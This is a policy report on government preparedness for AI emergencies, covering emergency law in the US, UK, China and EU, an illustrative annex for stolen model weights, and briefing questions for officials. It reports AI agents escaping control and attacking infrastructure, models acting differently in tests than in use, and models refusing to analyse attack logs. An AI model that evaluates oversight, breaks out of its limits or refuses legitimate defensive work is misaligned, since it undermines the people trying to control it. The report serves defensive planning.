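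The post, quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), gives the force the broad job of coordinating the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. Those aims can conflict. In the runaway research scenario, stopping a dangerous system means giving up some of the lead, and the same officials would be responsible for both aims.

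Reports differ on who heads the force. Fortune names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, while *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names him and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as joint leaders. The other members named in the two accounts are the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the government's personnel office and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for. Those responsibilities were therefore still officially undecided at the end of 2026.

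The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, which helps when a warning has to reach the president within hours. But a social media post creates no legal powers, so the force can use only those its members' agencies already have. These are poorly suited to an AI emergency. The director of national intelligence can share warnings but cannot order a company to switch anything off. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but this usually takes months or years.

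CISA's absence has drawn the most criticism. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted it the day after the announcement. A month later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that experts warned the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The criticism is convincing, because CISA routinely warns power and water companies, and a new White House group would have to build those contacts from nothing. CISA still has some role in AI policy, since it helped write the ten practices that came out the same month.

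Adding CISA would also achieve less than it once would have. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump and has scaled back its help to infrastructure operators. In mid-November, CISA still had an acting director while the Senate considered Trump's nominee, a security executive from the software company Palantir. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) describes wider turnover among the administration's top cyber officials, so a contact list that includes them needs frequent checking.

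Another proposal would designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy or banking, with CISA as its lead agency. Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that this would give the industry access to federal services and tools. It would also settle which agency an AI company should call first.

Some planning may be secret. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the White House was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". Secrecy makes sense for the details of how to protect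 model weights, but a state governor or a grid operator cannot carry out a plan they have never seen.

### Could the president order a company to stop a model?

Most early steps need no legal power if the company agrees to them. The law matters if the company refuses, or wants to stop but fears that its customers will sue. No American statute clearly lets the president order a domestic developer to switch off its own model. Of the three emergency laws that come up most often, only one offers even a plausible argument that the president has this power.

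The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, and allocate materials, services and facilities, to promote national defence. Congress has defined national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so the government could try to stop a training run indirectly. It could place a priority order for all the computing power in the developer's data centre and use it for defensive work, which would leave no machines for the training run. The act also shields a company from damages for obeying, which would help a willing developer whose customers objected.

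A court might well reject this. Congress wrote the act to get things produced, and a judge could regard an order for unneeded computing power as a pretext. The penalty for wilful disobedience is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and the fine would be trivial for a frontier developer. Most of the act also expires unless Congress periodically renews it. The act has been more useful for obtaining information. In October 2023, President Biden relied on it in an executive order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

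The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is stronger, but it requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. Once the president has declared a national emergency over such a threat, he can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The act suits the theft of a model fairly well, because the government could forbid American cloud companies to serve the thief, but not a case in which an American developer's own system is misbehaving. It also exempts informational materials, and a lawyer could argue that openly published weights qualify. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in February 2026, when it ruled that the power to regulate imports does not include imposing tariffs, so officials should not count on a broad reading.

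The Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law, funds and organises help. The president can declare an emergency whenever states need federal assistance to save lives or avert a catastrophe, and a blackout caused by AI agents could qualify. A major disaster declaration provides more aid. It covers natural catastrophes and any fire, flood or explosion, so a cyberattack that only cuts the power might not qualify. Neither declaration gives anyone the power to issue orders to an AI company.

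Other laws cover narrower cases. The table gives a judgement on each, and a court could disagree with any of them.

| Power | Main condition | Could it stop or isolate a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The order promotes national defence | Perhaps, by taking over the computing power |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A threat largely from abroad | Yes, for a foreign user of American servers. Probably not for an American developer |
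| Stafford Act | States need federal help | No |
| Communications Act, section 706 | War or a threat of war, for wired networks | Yes, by closing network facilities, at great cost to everyone else |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | An emergency threatening the security of the grid | Only as part of protecting the grid |
| Search warrant | A judge finds probable cause of a crime | Perhaps, for copies or tools left on hacked computers |

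The power in the last row has the best track record. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers whose owners had not removed them, and in 2024 it did something similar to routers that Chinese hackers had taken over. But if nobody told a rogue agent to break in, it is unclear whose crime a warrant against it would concern.

The president could also claim that the Constitution gives him the power. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In practice a company might obey an unlawful order, because few executives would want to contest it in court while their model was attacking hospitals. But it would still take time for the government's lawyers to draft the order and for the company's lawyers to advise on it.

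### What outside experts have proposed

American preparations were already insufficient in November 2025, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS pointed out that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise. It expected them to share less information voluntarily as they had more to lose by being open, and argued that they lack the knowledge and commercial incentive to manage risks to national security.

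CNAS appeals to the administration's own priorities by arguing that an AI disaster could set the industry back for decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. The comparison is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks preparation and innovation must conflict, although the nuclear industry also had other problems, including high costs. The table compares some of CNAS's recommendations with what was publicly known in early December 2026.

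| CNAS's recommendation | Position a year later |
|---|---|
| Make the Commerce Department's AI testing centre the lead agency on AI risks | The centre tests models and co-wrote the ten practices, but the Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy |
| Create a working group led by the White House's science office and the National Security Council | The force fills part of this role under different leaders |
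| Prepare contingency plans for AI risk scenarios | No public plan |
| Plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary methods fail | No public plan, and federal testing is still voluntary |
| Set up a way to review incidents and learn from them | The government dismissed the members of the nearest equivalent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in January 2025 |

The US government has made the most progress on coordination, for which CNAS proposed a new group of officials, and the least on measures that would create binding obligations in advance.

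Wasil and colleagues wanted to go beyond a working group and create an AI version of the White House's pandemic office. No such AI office existed at the end of 2026, and the Super Intelligence Force has no legal duty to make sure that plans exist. Even a law creating an AI office might not make a president use it. Congress created the pandemic office by statute, yet it had hardly any staff left by the middle of 2025.

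A proposed bill to require a kill switch would ensure that developers are able to stop their systems, but it would not supply the missing power, which is the authority to make them do so. A legal requirement might have shortened OpenAI's ten-day search for running versions, for example by forcing developers to keep a complete list of copies, but it would do nothing about a stolen copy.

### The United Kingdom

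British ministers have broader emergency powers than the American president, but can use them only once serious damage is close. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to energy and money supplies, communications and health services, so an AI-run attack on the grid would qualify. Ministers can then make emergency regulations before Parliament has voted on them. The regulations can requisition property or prohibit specified activities, which could include running a particular AI model.

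Ministers can make emergency regulations only if an emergency is under way or about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing law is too slow or too weak. In the runaway research scenario, acting is easiest early on, when ministers would struggle to show that damage was about to occur. The regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days, and they expire after 30 days even if approved, though ministers can make new ones. The government has never used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

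The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has found that powers for an AI emergency are missing. Ministers would need to be able to pause a system, inspect it or preserve its records before anyone could prove that a disaster was near, and the act appears not to provide for this. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to judge such a case, but the government set it up without statutory powers. Ministers' reach would also be limited because the leading developers are American and British regulations cannot shut down servers in the United States.

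The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would fill part of the gap by letting ministers give directions to essential services and large data centres for national security reasons. Ministers could use such a direction to disconnect a rented data centre in Britain without making emergency regulations.

The National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst case for each sudden danger, such as a pandemic or a failure of the national grid, and planners use it to work out what they would need. In the 2023 edition the government instead classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up over time, and in July 2025 it covered AI in a separate analysis of chronic risks. This classification fits job losses or disinformation, but it gives emergency planners no worst case for sudden events, including the thefts and breakouts that would most need a plan.

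Under British practice, one department leads the response to each kind of emergency, and ministers meet in a crisis committee called COBR when several departments are involved. An AI emergency could start as a cyberattack, a terrorist plot or a fault at a company, each with a different lead department, so the first meeting might have to settle who is in charge.

### China

China has gone further than the others in naming AI as a source of national emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

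Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. One entry on a list is weak evidence for that, since a security incident can be quite small. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document updated in September 2025, is better evidence because it names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks.

TC260, a national standards committee, issued the practical instructions the same month in a guide for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide sorts security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. It follows the four phases of China's general emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Companies and local governments should therefore mean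 the same thing by each phase, which the American documents do not ensure.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's main AI regulator. Providers of AI services that are open to the public and could influence opinion must register their models with it and pass a security assessment before release. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a region during a major security incident. This gives Chinese officials a clearer legal basis for disconnecting a data centre than American officials have, and a Chinese company would be much less likely than an American one to challenge the disconnection in court.

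The existing rules are weakest before a model is released. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. An assessment checks, among other things, whether a model upholds "core socialist values". The registration rules are for public services, so a laboratory could run a powerful model internally for months without triggering them.

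Voluntary commitments cover part of this. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to test their models before release and throughout their use. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead to limits on a model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require a version of this, with developers stating in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do at each threshold. This would strengthen the first two phases but leave response and recovery as they are, because Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in helping people cope with them.

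### The European Union

The EU has the most explicit power to take a model off the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, compared with $10,000 under the Defense Production Act.

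These are product safety powers, and they work at the pace of product safety cases. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and it normally needs an evaluation before it can require the developer to reduce a risk. Withdrawing a model from the market does not switch off a copy in a data centre abroad. It is uncertain how far the rules cover a model that its developer uses only internally, and the runaway research scenario begins with such a model.

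The EU's voluntary Code of Practice could give officials earlier notice. As Zhang and colleagues explain, companies that sign it define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached. They also estimate when they might go beyond the highest level. Crisis planners could use these estimates to prepare in advance, provided that the companies make them honestly and the AI Office passes them on.

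Passing it on matters because member states remain responsible for national security. The Commission can act against a model, but the 27 governments control the police, the intelligence services and most powers over electricity and networks. For large cyber incidents, they coordinate through a network of national authorities called EU-CyCLONe. That network would be well suited to coordinating the response to an AI-run attack, but much less so if a laboratory had lost track of its own system.

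### How would one government warn another?

Governments have several channels for warning each other about cyberattacks and military accidents, and they could use any of them for an AI warning. This would be easiest between allies, whose intelligence agencies and cyber centres talk every day. An international network of AI safety institutes has also connected AI testing bodies since November 2024, though its main work is research.

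Rivals have fewer options:

- The United States and Russia have exchanged messages about nuclear weapons through special centres since the late 1980s. In 2013 they agreed to use these for serious cyber incidents as well.
- The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008.
- The United Nations opened a directory of contact points for cyber incidents in 2024, and more than 100 countries have joined.

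A government may not answer a call even when the line works. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government could also easily distrust a warning about AI. If a rival asked it to shut down its data centres because a rogue system was spreading, the shutdown would help the rival win the AI race.

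No AI equivalent exists of the 1986 convention, written within months of Chernobyl, that requires countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them across a border. CNAS recommends that the United States talk to other countries, "including adversaries", about how to respond to AI incidents in real time. The governments would not need to agree on how dangerous AI is. Two governments could begin by each naming an office to answer the other's messages and agreeing what a first message should contain.

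### Should governments get new emergency powers?

The best evidence on what American experts consider workable comes from a RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In January and February 2025, 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy rated 11 categories of legal and policy measures in three rounds.

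The experts were unenthusiastic about most of the measures, and their doubts about feasibility grew in later rounds. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely in the next five to ten years.

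Events since then have mostly fitted these views. The federal government has chosen voluntary practices, a voluntary accord and an offer of protection for companies that report incidents, while the states have passed the binding laws. But the experts answered more than a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and some might answer differently now, especially about feasibility, which depends on politics and can change quickly after a shock.

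The study also concerned measures that would give developers reasons to make a catastrophe less likely in ordinary times, whereas an emergency order applies to one company for a few days after something has gone wrong. The experts' low opinion of restrictions on actors is a reason for caution about such orders, but it doesn't settle whether they would work. Voluntary measures have limits in an emergency too, because the company that most needs stopping may refuse to cooperate.

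The serious objection to a new power to stop models is that a president could abuse it. The president could threaten to halt a company's main product on security grounds to win a commercial or political dispute, or pause one company while a favoured rival catches up. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar threat in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military uses of its models. He proposed removing those limits by using the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed to supply the armed forces.

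However, if the law stays as it is, officials who lack a clear power can still pressure companies privately, through contracts and undisclosed agreements, and no judge reviews that pressure. A narrow statute might even reduce opportunities for abuse if it replaced some of this pressure.

The British act shows how to limit such a power, through a quick vote in Parliament and automatic expiry. An American version could let the president order a named company to pause or isolate a named system for 72 hours. The president would have to give written reasons the same day to a judge and to the leaders of both parties in Congress, and only a court could extend the order. The government would compensate the company if the alarm proved false, which would give officials a reason to be careful and companies less reason to resist.

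The cost of needless pauses would be tolerable. In the earlier example with invented figures, about 2.5 false alarms a year survived a second check, and a day's stoppage cost $20 million. Even if officials ordered a full 72-hour pause each time, the total would be about $150 million a year, and most companies would presumably pause without an order. The harder problem is the risk of letting a dangerous system restart, because 72 hours is too short to investigate a system that hides what it is doing. The judge would often have very little evidence when deciding whether to extend the pause.

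## What should the written plan say?

A written plan should make clear who may use the legal powers and whom the official on duty should call first. The powers are of little use if that official doesn't know. The plan should also be simple enough for a tired person to follow at three in the morning. American emergency managers have a standard layout for such plans, and most of it suits AI.

### The base plan and its annexes

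FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), the main federal guide for people who write these plans, describes a three-part layout. The base plan sets out who is in charge, who may activate the plan and which organisation does which job. Each functional annex covers one job that many emergencies require, such as communications or public warnings. Each hazard annex contains only what is specific to one danger, such as floods.

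The guide's pandemic example shows how the parts fit together. An annex on mutual aid explains how to borrow staff and equipment from neighbouring areas. The pandemic annex doesn't repeat this, but warns that the neighbours may need everything they have. An AI annex could treat communications the same way. The communications annex would list the usual phone numbers and email addresses, and the AI annex would warn that an intruder may be reading the email.

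FEMA also accepts a stand-alone plan for a particular hazard, as long as the base plan refers to it and summarises how the two fit together. A separate plan is useful for the theft of a model's weights, because a government may want to keep the details secret but still tell every agency that the plan exists. The contents are much the same either way.

### What an AI annex adds

Most of an AI annex is information that would take too long to find during an emergency. It should name a technical contact at each leading developer who can stop a model without asking anyone else, and a second person for nights and holidays. It should also list similar contacts at cloud companies and at the firms that run large clusters of AI chips, because these companies can disconnect a customer when the developer can't.

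For each large data centre, planners should record the address, the operator, the network companies, the electricity utility, how long the backup power lasts, and which essential services depend on the computers inside. This list would also help a saboteur, so planners can put it in a restricted attachment. FEMA lets them protect the sensitive parts of a plan if they make the rest widely available.

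The plan should include separate instructions for handling evidence. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post, advises developers to spend the first six hours preserving evidence before they interpret it. They should secure the logs, record the exact versions of the models and tests, document the full sequence of prompts and outputs, and keep their observations separate from their interpretations. This is good advice because an early label such as "escape" or "bug" can influence which evidence people keep. The developer can usually collect the evidence fastest but may also have the most to lose from it, so the annex should ask the developer to send a copy to an outside investigator the same day.

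Investigators may also need AI tools. In *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the July attack*, James (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. An agency should find out before an emergency which models will analyse such logs, and keep one of them on its own computers.

Finally, responders need a way to talk that doesn't run through the affected systems. In July, any OpenAI team that planned its response on the company's own network might have been revealing the plan to the agents. The backup can be as simple as a separate phone line and a printed contact list.

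### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Wasil and colleagues want plans to give guidance on the first actions, as well as triggers, flowcharts and contacts. Their example is the *Emergency Response Guidebook* (2024), which firefighters use when a lorry or train carrying dangerous chemicals crashes. Suchak (2024) describes it as a rapid guide for the first minutes. The American, Canadian and Mexican governments write it together, and emergency services across North America get it free.

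A firefighter first checks for a sign that warns of explosives, then looks for a four-digit number on the vehicle, such as 1219 for the solvent isopropanol. An index matches the number to one of about 60 two-page guides. These few guides can cover a very large number of materials because many chemicals call for the same first steps. If there is no number, the firefighter can look up the material's name, match a warning sign, or go by the shape of the rail car or trailer.

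If none of this works, the firefighter uses the guide for unidentified cargo, *Guide 111* (NOAA's online copy, 2024). It says to keep people at least 100 metres away, or 800 metres if a tank is on fire, to stay upwind, and not to touch the spill. When several signs point to different guides, the firefighter starts with the most protective one and switches to a more specific guide once somebody has identified the material.

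The method works because every question is about something a person can see from a safe distance. A flowchart for AI could also start from what the duty officer can observe. The table is an illustration.

| What the duty officer knows | Page to open |
|---|---|
| Data is leaving the servers that hold a model's weights, and the developer can't explain it | Theft of weights |
| An AI agent is breaking its operator's limits | Uncontrolled agent |
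| A power company or bank is under attack, and AI agents may be involved | The ordinary cyber annex, plus the list of AI contacts |
| An AI provider reports that a customer is planning violence | Police referral |
| Something is wrong, AI may be involved, and nobody knows how | The default page |

The default page would be the AI equivalent of Guide 111. It might instruct responders to disconnect the affected computers from the network but leave them on, copy the logs, move to the backup phone line, and call the AI companies that could be involved. These steps make sense whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign state or a runaway agent.

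The comparison gets much weaker after the first hour. The law requires labels on dangerous cargo, but an attack by AI agents comes with no label. Chemists can work out how far a gas will spread, but nobody can set a 100-metre safety zone around software that may already be running in another country. Unlike a burning tank, OpenAI's agents also look for ways around the people trying to contain them.

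The rule of starting with the most protective guide is also riskier in AI emergencies. Keeping people away from a crashed lorry does little harm, but disconnecting a hospital's computers could kill patients. An AI version should therefore call for the most protective step that officials can quickly undo.

The flowchart in the *Emergency Response Guidebook* has a warning not to use it when more than one dangerous material is involved, and to phone for specialist help immediately. AI emergencies could easily combine too, for example if a thief used a stolen model to attack the electricity grid. The duty officer would then need to use the pages for both emergencies at once, with one person in charge of both.

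### An example: a two-page annex for stolen weights

The annex below is an illustration for the US federal government, which has not adopted it. Its official posts, figures and dates show the level of detail a real annex would need.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Start if any one of these is true, without waiting for proof. A developer cannot explain why 50 gigabytes or more have left the systems that hold a frontier model's weights within 30 days. An intelligence agency reports that someone is copying or selling the weights. The model turns up somewhere its developer never put it. |
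| Lead official | The national cyber director. First deputy: the head of the FBI's Cyber Division. Second deputy: the NSA's cybersecurity director. If the lead doesn't answer within ten minutes, the next person takes over with the same authority. |
| Hour 1 | The developer blocks outgoing traffic from the affected systems within ten minutes of its own alarm, leaves the machines switched on, and then phones the government's duty officer. The duty officer calls back on the listed number to check that the call is real, alerts the lead official and moves everyone to the backup phone line. If the warning came from elsewhere and the developer doesn't answer, the duty officer calls its cloud provider. |
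| Hour 6 | The developer reports which model is affected, how much data left, where it went and who had access, and marks each answer "known" or "not known". The FBI asks cloud and network companies along the route to keep their records and lock any copy they find. Intelligence agencies check for foreign involvement. The lead official briefs the president. |
| Day 1 | The lead official compares the developer's account with an independent source and records one of three findings: false alarm, possible theft or confirmed theft. Unless it is a false alarm, the developer describes the model's dangerous abilities, CISA warns the infrastructure operators most at risk, and the State Department calls the countries where a copy may be. |
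| Day 7 | Outside investigators report how the data got out and whether that route is closed. The developer reports software flaws that the stolen model could find. Cloud providers report whether any customer is running it. The lead official gives the president written options for the next three months. |
| Decisions only the president may take | Publicly accusing a foreign government, disrupting computers abroad, negotiating with whoever holds the weights, and using emergency powers against a company. If nobody can reach the president, the lead official continues with steps that officials can undo. |
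| Public message | "Someone may have copied an AI model from an American company. We do not yet know who, or whether the copy works. Please install software updates as soon as your devices offer them. We will give another update at 6 p.m. tomorrow." Publish after the day 1 finding unless it is a false alarm, or earlier if the news leaks. |
| Standing down | After a false alarm: when the developer and an independent source agree on what happened. After a theft: when the developer has closed the route, operators have had their warnings, and a named office has taken over the long-term search for copies. |
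| Review date | 1 March 2027, and within 14 days of any use or exercise. |

In the first hour of a weight theft, the developer has to block the traffic before it calls anyone, because the thief may need only minutes or hours to copy the weights. One terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of weights would take about two and a quarter hours to copy at one gigabit per second, and 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. That deadline is useful for coordinating the later response, but even at a tenth of a gigabit per second the thief would finish in about 22 hours.

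On the one-gigabit connection, the theft would reach the 50-gigabyte trigger after about seven minutes. If the developer blocked the traffic ten minutes later, the thief would have an eighth of the file, which is probably too little to run. With the same delay on the faster connection, the thief would have four-fifths of it. The annex works much better if the developer also limits how fast data can leave those systems, and that limit has to be in place before any emergency.

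FEMA recommends that outside reviewers read plans for terrorist and similar threats as an attacker would. If the only trigger were 50 gigabytes a day, a patient thief could take 49 a day and finish within three weeks. The 30-day total closes this gap, because a thief who stayed below it would need more than a year and a half. A thief might also pose as the developer on the phone to learn what the government knows, so the duty officer calls back.

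The conditions for standing down do not include recovering the stolen copy, because nobody could prove that no other copies exist. If the annex included that condition, the emergency response could never end. The danger would continue, since a thief could remove the safeguards from the model and distribute it widely, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. But one office can watch for that without keeping the whole government on alert.

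No country has much experience to draw on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The timings above are therefore estimates, and a drill with a real developer would probably change several of them.

Copying this annex and filling in new names would also be a mistake, because one person could do that without speaking to any AI company. FEMA warns that fill-in-the-blank templates get in the way of the learning and agreement that make a plan work. For example, the developer's security staff need to argue about the ten-minute rule before an emergency in which they have to follow it.

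### Why plans fail on paper

*Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, reports on a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025. Under the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only", it describes untested plans that have little to do with how organisations really operate. Staff may have had no training, or had it so long ago that they have forgotten it. Organisations may not have worked out which other teams they depend on, or tested their communication channels under realistic conditions.

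These points are informed opinion more than measurement. The Future Society did not count how many organisations have untested plans, and it notes that the points do not represent a consensus among the participants. The points are still credible, because the participants included staff of frontier AI companies and government safety institutes, and because the faults are familiar from other kinds of emergency planning.

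Stale contacts are the easiest fault to measure. Suppose, for example, that 3% of the entries on a contact list go out of date each month. After a year without updates, about 31% are wrong. If a warning has to pass through four people in turn, the chance that all four entries still work is about 23%. Listing two deputies for each person raises the chance of reaching someone at every step to about 89%. These figures assume that people change jobs independently, but a new administration can replace most of a list in a few weeks. Calling everyone on a list of 40 once a month to check their details would take only about three hours and 20 minutes, at five minutes per call.

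Plans also tend to assume that everyone will cooperate. According to the headline of James's article, OpenAI told Hugging Face about the July attack ten days after it happened. For most of that time OpenAI did not know that its own models were responsible, but a plan that starts with the developer's call would still have started late. FEMA recommends writing down such assumptions, so that responders can check them at the start, and explaining what to do if an important one proves false. In the theft annex, the call to the cloud provider is that fallback.

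Undefined authority is harder to fix, because a planner can't do it alone. When two organisations have the same task, FEMA wants one to have primary responsibility and the other to support it. Officials who write only that "relevant agencies will coordinate" put off the argument over who leads until the emergency, when it will do more harm. The Future Society warns that uncertainty about authority wastes critical time, and recommends emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds and defined leadership roles. The Super Intelligence Force in Washington is still working out the government's responsibilities, so the lead official's name may be the last detail planners can fill in when they write a real annex.

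FEMA lists excess length first among common mistakes. Plans often grow long because every agency wants its own concerns included, but responders do not read long plans in an emergency. A plan can also be too short to give useful direction. The best compromise is probably to put instructions for the first day on two pages and everything else in attachments, and to use short sentences, checklists and few abbreviations. The two pages would include the developer's phone number, which a duty officer needs immediately, and the legal analysis would go in an attachment for a lawyer to read later.

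### How often to revise it

The chemical guidebook needs a new edition only every three to four years, according to GPO's *Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA)*, a page in the US government's bookshop. The hazards of a chemical like isopropanol don't change between editions, but AI models change quickly. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a playbook from an American think tank, cites an estimate that their performance doubles every four months. At that rate, it would increase eightfold in one year and about 500-fold in three. "Performance" is a loose measure, and a model that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as dangerous. But an annex revised every three years would end up describing systems that hardly anyone still used.

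FEMA notes that some communities revise parts of their plans monthly and others yearly. Different parts of an AI plan need different revision schedules. The intervals in the table are judgements.

| Part of the plan | Regular review | Review early if |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers and names | Monthly, by calling them | Someone leaves, or a company reorganises |
| AI annexes, including triggers and timings | Every three months | A new model has a dangerous ability that earlier ones lacked, or an incident or exercise reveals a fault |
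| Base plan and division of responsibilities | Yearly | The law changes, or a new administration takes office |

Monthly changes are only practical if they don't need a minister's signature. FEMA recommends that the official who approves the plan delegate the authority to make specific kinds of change, and that planners record the date, author and content of each one. A duty officer could then correct a phone number the same day, while any change to the list of decisions reserved for the president would still need the president's approval.

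When a plan is revised often, staff may remember an older version. The Future Society mentions both forgotten training and procedures that advances in AI have made obsolete, and fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. Planners can limit this by keeping the steps in the same order and changing only the details. They should also describe models by what they can do instead of by name. An annex for "any model that can find unknown software flaws without help" will still apply after the next release, while an annex for one company's current product may not.

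## How can officials with little AI background prepare?

Even a short, up-to-date plan can fail if the official who receives a warning doesn't understand it. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a senior official who sees no danger in a model that is good at AI research. Such a model could speed up that research. At ten times the usual speed, a year of progress takes about five weeks, and the company's safety staff may be unable to check the results that quickly.

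### Threat awareness and technical skill

Hiring more engineers would not necessarily prevent this mistake, because an excellent engineer may never have considered what a foreign intelligence service would do with a stolen model. Wasil and colleagues distinguish technical AI skill, which people need to build or test a model, from threat awareness, which depends on other abilities, such as working out how a model could cause harm, forecasting what the next one will be able to do, and planning for it.

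Decision-makers mainly need to understand the threats. A minister can leave reading the logs to somebody else, but has to know why missing model weights matter and what the country loses by waiting until morning. Officials who know only the frightening scenarios, though, may treat every alarm as real, when most are false. They therefore also need enough technical knowledge to question a specialist, which they can probably learn in an afternoon.

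### What to learn before the first call

Officials should first remember that once a thief copies a model's weights, nobody can recall the copy. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer's model will run normally after a theft. The weights contain the results of expensive computing, data and research, and Wasil and colleagues point out that a thief may be able to use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

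An evaluation is a series of trials that shows what a model did under particular conditions. If the model does something dangerous, the testers learn that it can, but they learn much less if it doesn't, because they may have asked the wrong questions or stopped too early. In the British tests in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. At that rate, a tester would have had a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong in ten runs, and about an 8% chance in 30. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK's AI Security Institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some risks appear only once people are using a system.

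A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Training rewards the behaviour that developers can observe, so a model that can distinguish the two may learn to behave well only in tests, even if it has no secret plan. A model may also behave worse when the context suggests a simulation. Anthropic's models broke into real systems after their testers told them they were in one. An official should ask what information the model could have had about the test, and whether its behaviour in ordinary use matches the results.

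Finally, officials should know who can physically stop an AI system. A president or minister cannot shut it down directly, and each company involved can stop only the copies it controls. Officials therefore need to ask a named person to switch off a particular copy.

### Ten questions for the first briefing

An official without technical skill can judge many answers by whether the speaker gives specific facts, explains where they came from and says what is still unknown. Good answers often include bad news. The questions and answers below are invented examples.

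| Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and how do you know? | "An agent logged in to 12 outside servers overnight. The developer's logs and the victim's agree." | "The AI has gone rogue." |
| What don't you know yet? | "Whether it copied anything. We should know by noon." | "We have the full picture." |
| Why is this dangerous, without jargon? | "It finds ways into hospital computers faster than the hospitals can close them." | "It got 94% on a cyber benchmark." |
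| Could someone have copied the weights? | "Forty gigabytes left yesterday and we can't explain it. We have cut the connection." | "No, the model is still working normally." |
| How many copies are running, and where? | "Eleven, in two buildings. Two teams counted them separately." | "Only the company's, as far as we know." |
| Who can stop it, and have you spoken to them? | "The developer's duty engineer. She is on the other line and needs ten minutes." | "The company is dealing with it." |
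| Why didn't earlier tests show this? | "We ran 200 tests of an hour each. This agent had been running for two days." | "It passed all its safety tests." |
| What do we lose by waiting until tomorrow? | "The chance to stop the copying. The public statement can wait." | "We just need to act now." |
| What is the most innocent explanation? | "A faulty backup. The backup team can rule it out within the hour." | "There isn't one." |
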